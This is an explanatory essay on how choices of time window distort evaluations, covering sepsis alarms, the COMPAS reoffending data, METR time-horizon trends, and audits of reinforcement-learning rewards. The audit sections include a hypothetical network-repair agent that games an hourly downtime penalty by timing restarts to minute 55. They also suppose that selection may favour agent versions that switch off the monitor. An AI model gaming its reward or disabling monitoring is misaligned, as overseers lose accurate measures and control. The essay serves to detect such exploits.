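### Alarms during a hospital stay

A hospital alarm that recalculates a patient's risk every 15 minutes predicts the same outcome many times. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals use, scores each patient from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Researchers usually evaluate such models by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

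Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the first version of Epic's model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. When they gave each stay a single score, the AUROC was 0.63. They also calculated the AUROC over fixed periods of 4, 8, 12 and 24 hours. The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, although it raised alerts in 18% of stays. Epic had reported much better accuracy. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two teams defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently.

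In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared several periods for the second version, using 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The ranges below show the lowest and highest values among the four systems.

| What they scored | AUROC | Share of alerts followed by sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each stay once | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
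| Each prediction, for sepsis within 4 hours | 0.75–0.86 | 2–4% |
| Each prediction, for sepsis within 12 hours | 0.75–0.85 | 3–5% |
| Each prediction, for sepsis later in the stay | 0.72–0.83 | 13–26% |

Scoring the sepsis model over a longer period after each prediction slightly lowers its AUROC, but more of its alerts are correct because sepsis has more time to develop. A longer period can therefore make the model look better or worse, depending on the measure.

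A sepsis prediction model can be scored once per hospital stay or on each prediction it makes. Scoring once per stay gives the model credit if any alert precedes sepsis. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to 31,951 stays in a three-hospital system near Boston. With one score per stay, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for every true one. When they scored individual predictions for sepsis within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

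Tuttle and colleagues scored each stay by its highest prediction, taken from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and from the whole stay for everyone else. The comparison therefore partly reflects how long people stay. Among patients without sepsis, the median stay was 4.7 hours, and a quarter stayed longer than 30.4 hours. An alarm that went off at random on 1% of its checks would flag 17% of patients who stayed 4.7 hours and 71% of those who stayed 30.4 hours. Tuttle and colleagues conclude that, overall, this approach makes a model look better than it is.

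They also simulated the common practice of silencing alerts for eight hours after each one. The AUROC dropped to 0.53, hardly better than chance, probably because early false alerts silenced later ones that would have come closer to onset. These results come from one hospital system and a version of the model not adjusted to local patients, whereas all four systems in the larger study used adjusted versions.

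### Predictions made after doctors have acted

Doctors often suspect sepsis before a patient's records meet the formal definition. An alert that comes after they have ordered antibiotics is of little use, even if it comes before the official onset. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra et al., 2024) measured how much this mattered for the first version of Epic's sepsis model, using the highest score within each period for 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan.

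| Predictions counted | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of alerts that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the sepsis definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before that and before staff ordered tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model's accuracy therefore ranged from strong to slightly worse than chance, depending only on which of its predictions counted. In 85% of cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the definition of sepsis. Antibiotics were one of the model's inputs, so its predicted risk could rise because a doctor had already recognised the problem.

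Another cause of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47 is that less information is available early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that did not use doctors' orders, and its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. By that comparison, more than half of the drop for Epic's model may reflect the difficulty of predicting earlier.

An Epic spokesperson replied that other organizations had studied the model in clinical use and reported benefits for patients, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. An alert could improve care in ways that an AUROC does not measure, but an AUROC of 0.87 would be poor evidence of such improvement.

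The second version does not seem to have the same weakness. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only predictions made before staff acted, its AUROC was 0.80–0.90, compared with 0.82–0.92 without that restriction. But in August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the first version.

### A two-year cut-off that applied to only some people

A score can also be wrong because it covers different periods for different people. Some US courts use a score called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica studied defendants in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people. ProPublica published its data, which became a standard benchmark for research on fairness in algorithms.

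Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an error in the file that most researchers used. The file was meant to show who had reoffended within two years. ProPublica had collected arrests up to the end of March 2016, so only people screened by 1 April 2014 could have two full years of records. ProPublica kept people screened after that date only if they had reoffended. For example, if two people were screened in September 2014 and only one was arrested, in January 2015, only that person stayed in the file.

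This left 998 extra reoffenders in a file of 7,214 people. Removing them changes some results but not others. ("High" here includes the scores that COMPAS labels medium.)

| Measure | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffended within two years | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| People with high scores who reoffended | 61% | 52% |
| People with low scores who did not reoffend | 69% | 76% |
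| Black non-reoffenders with high scores | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| White non-reoffenders with high scores | 23.5% | 23.5% |

The error raised the measured reoffending rate by 8.8 percentage points, or about a quarter. ProPublica's best-known finding is that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have high scores. The error does not affect this finding, because the comparison leaves out everyone who reoffended. It also has little effect on the share of reoffenders with low scores, because the 998 extra people had high scores about as often as other reoffenders.

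Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, had defended the score with a different measure, the share of people with high scores who did not go on to reoffend. Correcting the error raises that share from 39% to 48%. Northpointe had used ProPublica's file for its reply without noticing the problem. Barenstein thinks the practical importance may be limited, because the error was in the data for testing COMPAS and probably not in the data Northpointe used to build it. But a new model trained on the uncorrected file would overestimate reoffending.

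### How fast the length of AI tasks doubles

The period also matters when evaluators fit a trend to scores from many models. In March 2025, METR reported that the 50% time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR had changed the tasks between the two reports and many new models had appeared, so the shorter doubling time may not mean that progress became twice as fast.

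METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an intermediate update, makes it possible to separate the effect of the period from that of the tasks, because METR estimated doubling times with both its earlier set of 170 tasks and an expanded set of 228.

| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

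With the original tasks, starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2019 shortens the doubling time by 44%. Changing the tasks shortens it by about 20% if the trend starts in 2023 or 2024. The two columns use slightly different sets of models, and the first row shows no difference partly because METR kept its old estimates for the three earliest models. Horizons grow 3.6-fold in a year at a doubling time of 196 days, and 17-fold at 89 days.

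The revised set had more than twice as many tasks that take people at least eight hours. With this set, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for the newer GPT-5 rose by 55%. These changes made the trend steeper, although the models had not changed.

The November doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days. Progress seems to have sped up if this is compared with the original seven months, but slowed down if it is compared with 89 days. Neither comparison is reliable, because the November report used new, harder tasks. Comparing individual models has the same problem. In January, METR estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. An increase from 320 minutes to 27 hours in a year would mean a doubling time of about five months, but Opus 4.5 might have had a different horizon on the new tasks.

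News reports can mix up the periods too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in METR's original chart as four months. METR first reported seven months, and four months is close to the estimate for models from 2023.

### Separating a real acceleration from the choice of period

A trend fitted to a long period can keep getting steeper after progress has settled at a new pace. Suppose horizons doubled every 7 months until the start of 2024 and every 3.5 months afterwards. Measured between the first and last dates, the doubling times in months would be

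| Measured from the start of | To the start of 2025 | To the start of 2026 | To the start of 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| 2022 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| 2024 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Someone who updated the 2019 figure every year would see a steady acceleration, although the pace changed only once. A better test for a real change is to compare periods that do not overlap, using the same tasks. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time on METR's tasks at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025, compared with about 210 days historically. These figures come from fairly few models but, like METR's estimates with the original tasks, they suggest that progress sped up.

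Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found an acceleration on three of four measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. It found none on the fourth, where models had no external tools, but that measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

Mistakes in METR's human completion times probably do not explain the trend in its time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend allowing for errors in those times. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, but every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. This makes sense, because multiplying every horizon by the same number does not change the doubling time. An error that grew with task length could still affect the trend. For instance, METR may have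 recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

Together, these results are good evidence of a real acceleration on software and mathematics tasks with checkable answers, probably beginning around 2024. Its size is much less certain, and the evidence is weaker for tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

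The choice of period greatly affects forecasts. A horizon of 320 minutes grows to about 19 hours in a year if it doubles every 196 days, but to about 92 hours if it doubles every 89 days. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecaster's choice between such trends. The long-run trend implied a horizon of slightly under 20 hours at the end of 2026, and the forecaster raised this to 24 in case the recent, faster trend was real. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, already had a horizon of about 12 hours.

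Claims about acceleration inside AI companies also depend on the baseline period. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. That baseline falls mostly or entirely within the faster period, so comparing with earlier years would probably give a higher ratio. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check how much the estimate depends on the baseline.

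## Auditing time choices in AI training

Many of the errors in earlier sections lasted because nobody wrote down a time choice or tried an alternative. AI developers could do both. Machine-learning researchers already check whether information from the test data has leaked into training, and psychologists already rerun analyses under many defensible choices. The record and tests proposed below adapt these methods to time choices in training.

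A hypothetical company trains a language-model agent to repair faults in a simulated computer network. Each episode covers one fault and lasts up to 40 turns. In each turn the agent reads a log, changes a setting, waits or restarts a machine. The faults slow the network's service without stopping it, but a restart stops it for ten minutes. The agent earns a reward of 1 if the service works 30 minutes after the repair, and loses 0.2 for each clock hour with more than five minutes of downtime. To encourage speed, the company discounts rewards by a factor of 0.97 per turn.

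### A record of each choice

The company could keep a record like this for the downtime penalty.

| Choice | Entry | Who chose it and why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit | One minute, which counts as down if the service is down when it starts | The monitoring software's default |
| Window length | One hour | The operations team, to match its own reports |
| Offset | On the hour | Nobody; the code rounds times down to the hour |
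| Aggregation rule | Add up the downtime and subtract 0.2 if it exceeds five minutes | The reward designer |
| Partial windows | An unfinished hour counts as a full one | Nobody; a side effect of the code |
| Late data | The program drops reports that arrive after the episode | An engineer, to avoid delaying training |

An auditor can start with the entries marked "nobody" or "default" in the last column, because nobody has defended them. A deliberate choice also needs a reason. Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022), in *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems*, note that researchers may tune the horizon in the lab until the agent behaves as they want. In the real world, harms that occur beyond that horizon then fall on other people. The people a system scores also need to see the record, as the carers in the Sayce review did.

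*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes the closest existing document, the Reward Report, for systems that keep learning or are updated after release. The report has six sections, from the system's purpose to its maintenance, and ends with a log of changes. The template covers the planning horizon, how often developers retrain the system, and whether they measure things consistently over time. It has no question about window length, offset or aggregation rule. A developer could record all three under "Measurement details", but that entry is blank in the example report for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3.

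Another example, about a hypothetical system that manages traffic at a motorway exit, documents time better. It converts a discount factor of 0.999 into a half-life of about 700 steps, or slightly over two minutes. But it gives the planning horizon in metres, and its change log records an increase from 500 to 800. A car at 100 km/h covers 800 metres in about 29 seconds, much less than the half-life. Adding the six rows above to the template, with every duration in seconds or days, would reveal such differences.

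### What training libraries disclose

Documentation for training software discloses some of these choices well. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a guide to part of its TRL library, gives the formulas for per-answer averaging, all-token averaging and division by a constant. It also lists the metrics logged during training, including the share of answers cut off by the length limit, the average length of all answers, and the average length of finished answers.

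However, the name of a method does not identify its averaging rule. The original GRPO averages within each answer first, while TRL's GRPO tool averages over all tokens by default. According to verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, verl has the same default, and all its GRPO example scripts use it. A paper that reports training "with GRPO" in either library could therefore have used a different rule from the original. Papers may also omit the maximum answer length. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* notes that the original GRPO paper "doesn't specify its hyperparameters" and substitutes settings from a later DeepSeek paper, including a limit of 32,768 tokens.

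Swift's *Loss Types*, from a third library, states whether a rule divides by the tokens on one processor or on all of them. A developer needs this to know whether splitting a batch will change the weights. These pages describe what the software can do, but only the settings file from a particular run shows what a developer did. Verma keeps a manifest for each run and links reported numbers to it. The time record could go in the same file.

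### Five tests

Once the record exists, an auditor can change one entry at a time and see what happens.

| Test | What it can detect | What counts as failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Move the offset | Scores that depend on where the cuts fall | Two agents swap places, or actions cluster around a boundary |
| Vary the length | Late consequences, or bursts hidden in a long window | The preferred agent changes within a range of lengths that the designers consider defensible |
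| Recompute from raw timestamps | Errors from rounding, time zones, late records or filled gaps | The score changes by enough to alter a decision |
| Reorder events within a window | Order that matters in reality but not in the score | Two orders score the same although one is clearly worse |
| Compare rankings | Whether the other changes would affect which agent the company chooses | A reversal too large to be chance |

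When an auditor changes the length of a window, any threshold has to change with it. A limit of five minutes of downtime per hour becomes two hours per day. The average limit is the same, but the daily window permits a single two-hour outage.

Raw timestamps can expose errors in the unit of time. An outage from 10:00:05 to 10:00:55 counts as zero minutes in the record above, because the service was up at 10:00:00 and 10:01:00. An outage from 10:00:50 to 10:01:10 counts as a full minute, although it was less than half as long.

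Reordering an agent's steps requires a simulator or someone who understands the task. Suppose the agent backs up the data before changing a risky setting in one episode, and after changing it in another. If nothing goes wrong, both episodes earn the same reward, but an engineer would object to the second. The binned insulin records lost the order of events in the same way.

Before testing, the company should decide how large a difference would change its choice, and then collect enough episodes to detect it. Verma reports an evaluation whose ranking changed when the sample grew from 36 to 500. At a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 samples and 2 with 500. Rescoring the same episodes under two rules is more precise than comparing two separate samples, which can also differ by chance.

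### The tests on the network agent

The agent can repair a fault by restarting a machine, which takes one turn and ten minutes, or by reading five logs and changing one setting, which takes six turns but only 12 seconds. The table gives the return from each plan, with the best in each column in bold. The second column of returns applies a discount factor of 0.97 per minute until the repair is complete.

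| Plan | Discount per turn | Discount per minute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restart at once | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Wait until five to the hour, then restart | **0.97** | At most 0.74 |
| Read five logs and change a setting | 0.86 | **0.99** |

A restart that begins at 9:55 causes five minutes of downtime in each of two hours, so it avoids the penalty. Waiting for that moment takes one turn, however long the wait, so later rewards are discounted by only one turn. The exploit depends on both where the hour boundaries fall and discounting per turn. Discounting by elapsed time instead removes the advantage of waiting without changing the penalty.

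An auditor could find this in the logs quite easily. If restarts were unrelated to the clock, about one in 60 would begin at any given minute past the hour. A large cluster at minute 55 would suggest that the agent had learned where the boundary was.

The auditor next checks why each episode ended. Suppose the company uses GRPO with eight attempts at each fault, and on one fault four attempts succeed, two fail and two reach the 40-turn limit. Ignoring the discount and the downtime penalty, counting the last two as failures gives each success an advantage of +1 and every other attempt −1. Leaving them out gives each success +0.71 and each of the two failures −1.41. Swift's *DAPO* explains that a model cannot easily tell whether a cut-off answer scored badly for its quality or its length, which is a reason to leave such attempts out. The audit fails if the log and the training program disagree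 about why an episode ended, for example if a simulator crash is recorded as a finished repair.

The auditor can also calculate how much of the training weight goes to long attempts. On another fault, six attempts succeed with 2,000 tokens each and two fail with 8,000 each. The failures carry 50% of the total weight under per-answer averaging and 80% under all-token averaging. The auditor can calculate these weights from the logs alone, although the gradient also depends on how sensitive each token's probability is to the model's parameters. The metrics that TRL lists do not separate the lengths of successful and failed attempts, so the company would have to save each attempt's length and outcome. TRL also excludes tool output from its length counts, which is appropriate here because the agent did not write that text.

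To check credit per turn, the company can restore the simulator to the moments just before and just after a sample of turns and have a frozen copy of the agent try to finish the episode 20 times from each. If 16 attempts succeed from just before a setting change and 2 from just after it, the change did harm, and any positive credit the program gave it has the wrong sign. Checking 100 turns this way takes 4,000 partial episodes but no training.

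The 30-minute feedback cut-off needs a different check because the evidence comes after it. The company can let the simulation continue for a day after each repair. This would reveal, for example, a memory leak that a restart clears but that returns three hours later.

| Repair | Working after 30 minutes | Working after 24 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restart | 95% | 40% |
| Change the setting | 90% | 88% |

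The cut-off reverses the ranking here. With a live system, the company could run this check only if it kept collecting data after the reward window had closed. That takes little effort if planned in advance, but the company can't recover the missing data later.

Finally, the company saves 20 versions of the agent, runs each on a simulated network for a week and releases the one with the least recorded downtime. This selection is a longer outer loop, since it covers a week and each training episode covers only one fault. It may favour versions whose repairs last, but it may equally favour versions that switch off the monitor. The record should include the number of versions, the length of the trial and the measure. The company should then test the winner on new weeks, because even if all 20 were equally good, the best would appear about 1.9 standard deviations better than average by chance.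 Krueger and colleagues' unit tests for hidden incentives could show whether the loop encourages behaviour that ordinary training would not.

### Why rescoring is not enough

Most of these checks take little compute because they use existing episodes or a frozen agent. They can show how another rule would have scored the agent's behavior, but not what the agent would have learned to do under that rule.

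Suppose the auditor moves the start of each hour to half past. Restarting at five to the hour now incurs the penalty, so its return, discounted per turn, falls from 0.97 to 0.78, below the 0.86 for changing the setting. This rescoring overstates the benefit of the new offset, because an agent trained with that offset would learn to restart at 25 past and earn 0.97 again.

Rescoring can also miss an exploit that the agent has not found yet. If the logged agent restarts machines at random times, about one restart in 60 avoids the penalty, and moving the offset hardly changes the agent's average score. A more capable agent, or the same one after longer training, might learn to time its restarts to avoid the penalty.

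Retraining is the more direct test, but it requires a full training run for every alternative, and usually several to allow for chance. Frost and colleagues could do many runs because their simulator was small, but few developers could do the same with a large language model. Auditors can reasonably start by rescoring every alternative, then retrain a small model on those that change the ranking and on any rule with a threshold or cap, even if rescoring showed no change. Small-model results are only a partial guide, since Pan and colleagues found that some exploits appear abruptly as models grow.

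In simple cases, an audit can use a search instead of training an agent. In the eight-day example, suppose harm each day is a whole number no higher than 3. A program that tries every pattern of harm can find that the worst two-day burst that escapes a penalty totals 6 with fixed windows and 4 with windows that start every day. The search finds these bursts whether or not any agent has learned to produce them.

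### Comparing reward functions without training

Another way to avoid training is to compare the reward functions themselves. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC for this. It first removes any potential-based shaping. For a step from state s to s′ with action a, it replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

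where E averages over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen collection of steps, called the coverage distribution. The distance is

√((1 − ρ)/2)

which is 0 for rewards that differ only in shaping or positive scale, and 1 for exact opposites. *STARC* (2023) later set out a general framework for such distances.

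EPIC is a research tool that compares rewards step by step, so it misses most choices about time. It assumes that both rewards use the same discount factor. If two objectives have identical rewards but different discount factors, time limits or aggregation rules, the EPIC distance between them is zero. It also assumes that the task never ends. In Grześ's example, shaping favoured the wrong goal because the episode ended there, yet the EPIC distance between the original and shaped rewards is zero.

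An auditor can include a time window in the comparison by adding the clock and the running total to the state. For the eight-day penalty, the state would hold today's harm, yesterday's harm and whether the day is odd or even. Suppose a quarter of the two-day stretches in the coverage distribution reach the threshold of 5, whichever day they start on. Each offset then gives a penalty on one step in eight, and the two offsets never give one on the same step. The correlation between the two rewards is −1/7 and the distance is 0.76, slightly more than the 0.71 between unrelated rewards.

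That result is arguably too alarming. If harm falls at random, both offsets give the same average penalty, and only an agent that times its harm would notice the difference. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that no such distance can set a minimum on how much worse an agent would do in every environment. They do prove a maximum. The return lost by optimizing the second reward instead of the first is at most

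16K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ)

where D is the distance, ‖R‖ measures the typical size of the first reward, and K is how many times more often a trained agent might take a step than that step appears in the coverage distribution. With γ at 0.99, K and ‖R‖ at 1 and a distance of 0.05, the maximum loss is 80. A reward of 1 on every step would be worth only 100, so this guarantees little. Exploits make it weaker still. An agent that times nearly every restart to a minute that random behaviour hits one time in 60 needs a K of about 60.

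### Leakage across time

Checks for leakage are more widely established. Leakage gives a model information during training that it would not have in real use, which usually makes its test score too high. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. When they corrected it in studies that predicted civil wars, complex models did no better than much older statistical methods.

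Kapoor and Narayanan's preprint *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) includes temporal leakage in its taxonomy. This occurs when a model meant to predict the future is tested on data from before its training data. The taxonomy also covers test data that depend on the training data, and missing values that researchers filled in using both sets. None of the errors in the civil-war studies could be found by reading the papers, so Kapoor and Narayanan propose an information sheet on which researchers have to justify how they separated the data.

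Time windows can cross the boundary between training and test data even when the dates look correct. Suppose the network company trains a model on data up to 30 June to predict whether a machine will fail within 30 days, and tests it on data from 1 July onward. The label for 20 June depends on what happens until 20 July, so training includes events from the test period. Leaving the last 30 days before the test out of the training data would prevent this. A seven-day average centred on 30 June has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it includes the first three days of July.

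A leakage check shows whether information crossed a time boundary, but not whether the boundary is in the right place. Hourly and daily windows can both pass the check and still produce different rankings of the same two agents.

### Choosing the alternatives

Every system has to divide time somewhere, so an auditor will always find an alternative that gives a different score. But some choices have better reasons than others, and some need not be fixed at all. The company could draw a new offset for each training episode and hide it from the agent, so that a restart at any given minute would escape the penalty only one time in 60. Random offsets would be unfair in a benefits system, but an agent in training has no claim to equal treatment.

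The number of alternatives is a more serious difficulty, since six choices with three options each give 729 combinations. Multiverse analysis, which reruns an analysis under every reasonable combination of choices, comes from a field with the same problem. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) describes the method and re-examines a finding that women's religiosity varied with fertility, in opposite directions for single women and those in relationships. The result depended partly on which days of the menstrual cycle counted as fertile, and papers by the same lead researcher had used days 6–14, 7–14, 8–14 or 9–17. Across combinations of windows like these with other defensible choices, the result was statistically significant in only 7 of 120 cases for the first study and 88 of 210 for the second.

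*One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) applied the method to models that predict who has public health insurance. Nine design choices gave 61,440 combinations, across which a measure of unfairness between racial groups ranged from 0 to 1, its full range. How the researchers divided the data into training and test sets explained 37.5% of the variation. The interaction between that choice and the cut-off for a positive prediction explained another 31.3%. An auditor who varied one choice at a time could have missed this interaction. The restart exploit also depends on two choices together.

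They also found that a random 1% of the combinations was enough to identify the most important choices, but was much less reliable for the minor ones. Even so, 1% of 61,440 is about 614 models, which is feasible only when each is small. For the network agent, 1% would be only seven combinations, too few to separate six choices and their interactions. Where the logs contain enough detail, the company could rescore all 729 combinations and retrain for only a handful.

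Larger audits are not always better. *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) points out that poor alternatives can swamp good ones. If each of five choices has two options and only one is justified, only one of the 32 combinations is fully justified. The paper separates options that are equivalent, options where one is better, and cases where nobody knows. For the network agent, different starting points for the hour are probably equivalent if nothing in the network follows an hourly cycle. Some feedback cut-offs are better than others, because 30 minutes of feedback cannot reveal a fault that returns after three hours. It may be unclear whether limiting downtime by the hour or by the day is better. A change of ranking counts against the objective most clearly when the options are equivalent, since they should give the same answer.

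Auditors could also choose a window that suits them. Simson and colleagues evaluated each model in 28 ways without changing the model itself. For 94.51% of the models, the unfairness score varied by at least 0.9. Some of this variation may reflect very small groups, because one of the options used the largest gap between any two racial groups. But the result shows how easily someone could make a discriminatory model look fair. A company could similarly report only the one offset at which its agent does well.

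The best protection is to fix the list of alternatives before seeing any results and then publish the results for all of them. *The Systematic Multiverse Analysis Registration Tool for defining multiverse analyses* presents software for the first step. *Visualizing vastness* covers ways to display very large sets of results, so that readers can compare the preferred estimate with the full range. People outside the company, including those the system affects, could add time windows to the list. Registration would not help if everyone involved overlooked the same choice, so the record has to come first.

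An objective can still be wrong even if changing the time window doesn't affect the score. If the company replaced its penalty with a fixed penalty for each second of downtime, the choice of window would no longer matter, but the agent might still learn to switch off the monitor. Agreement between windows is evidence only that the choice of window is not causing the problem. To find out whether less recorded downtime means a better service, the company would have to ask the people who use it.
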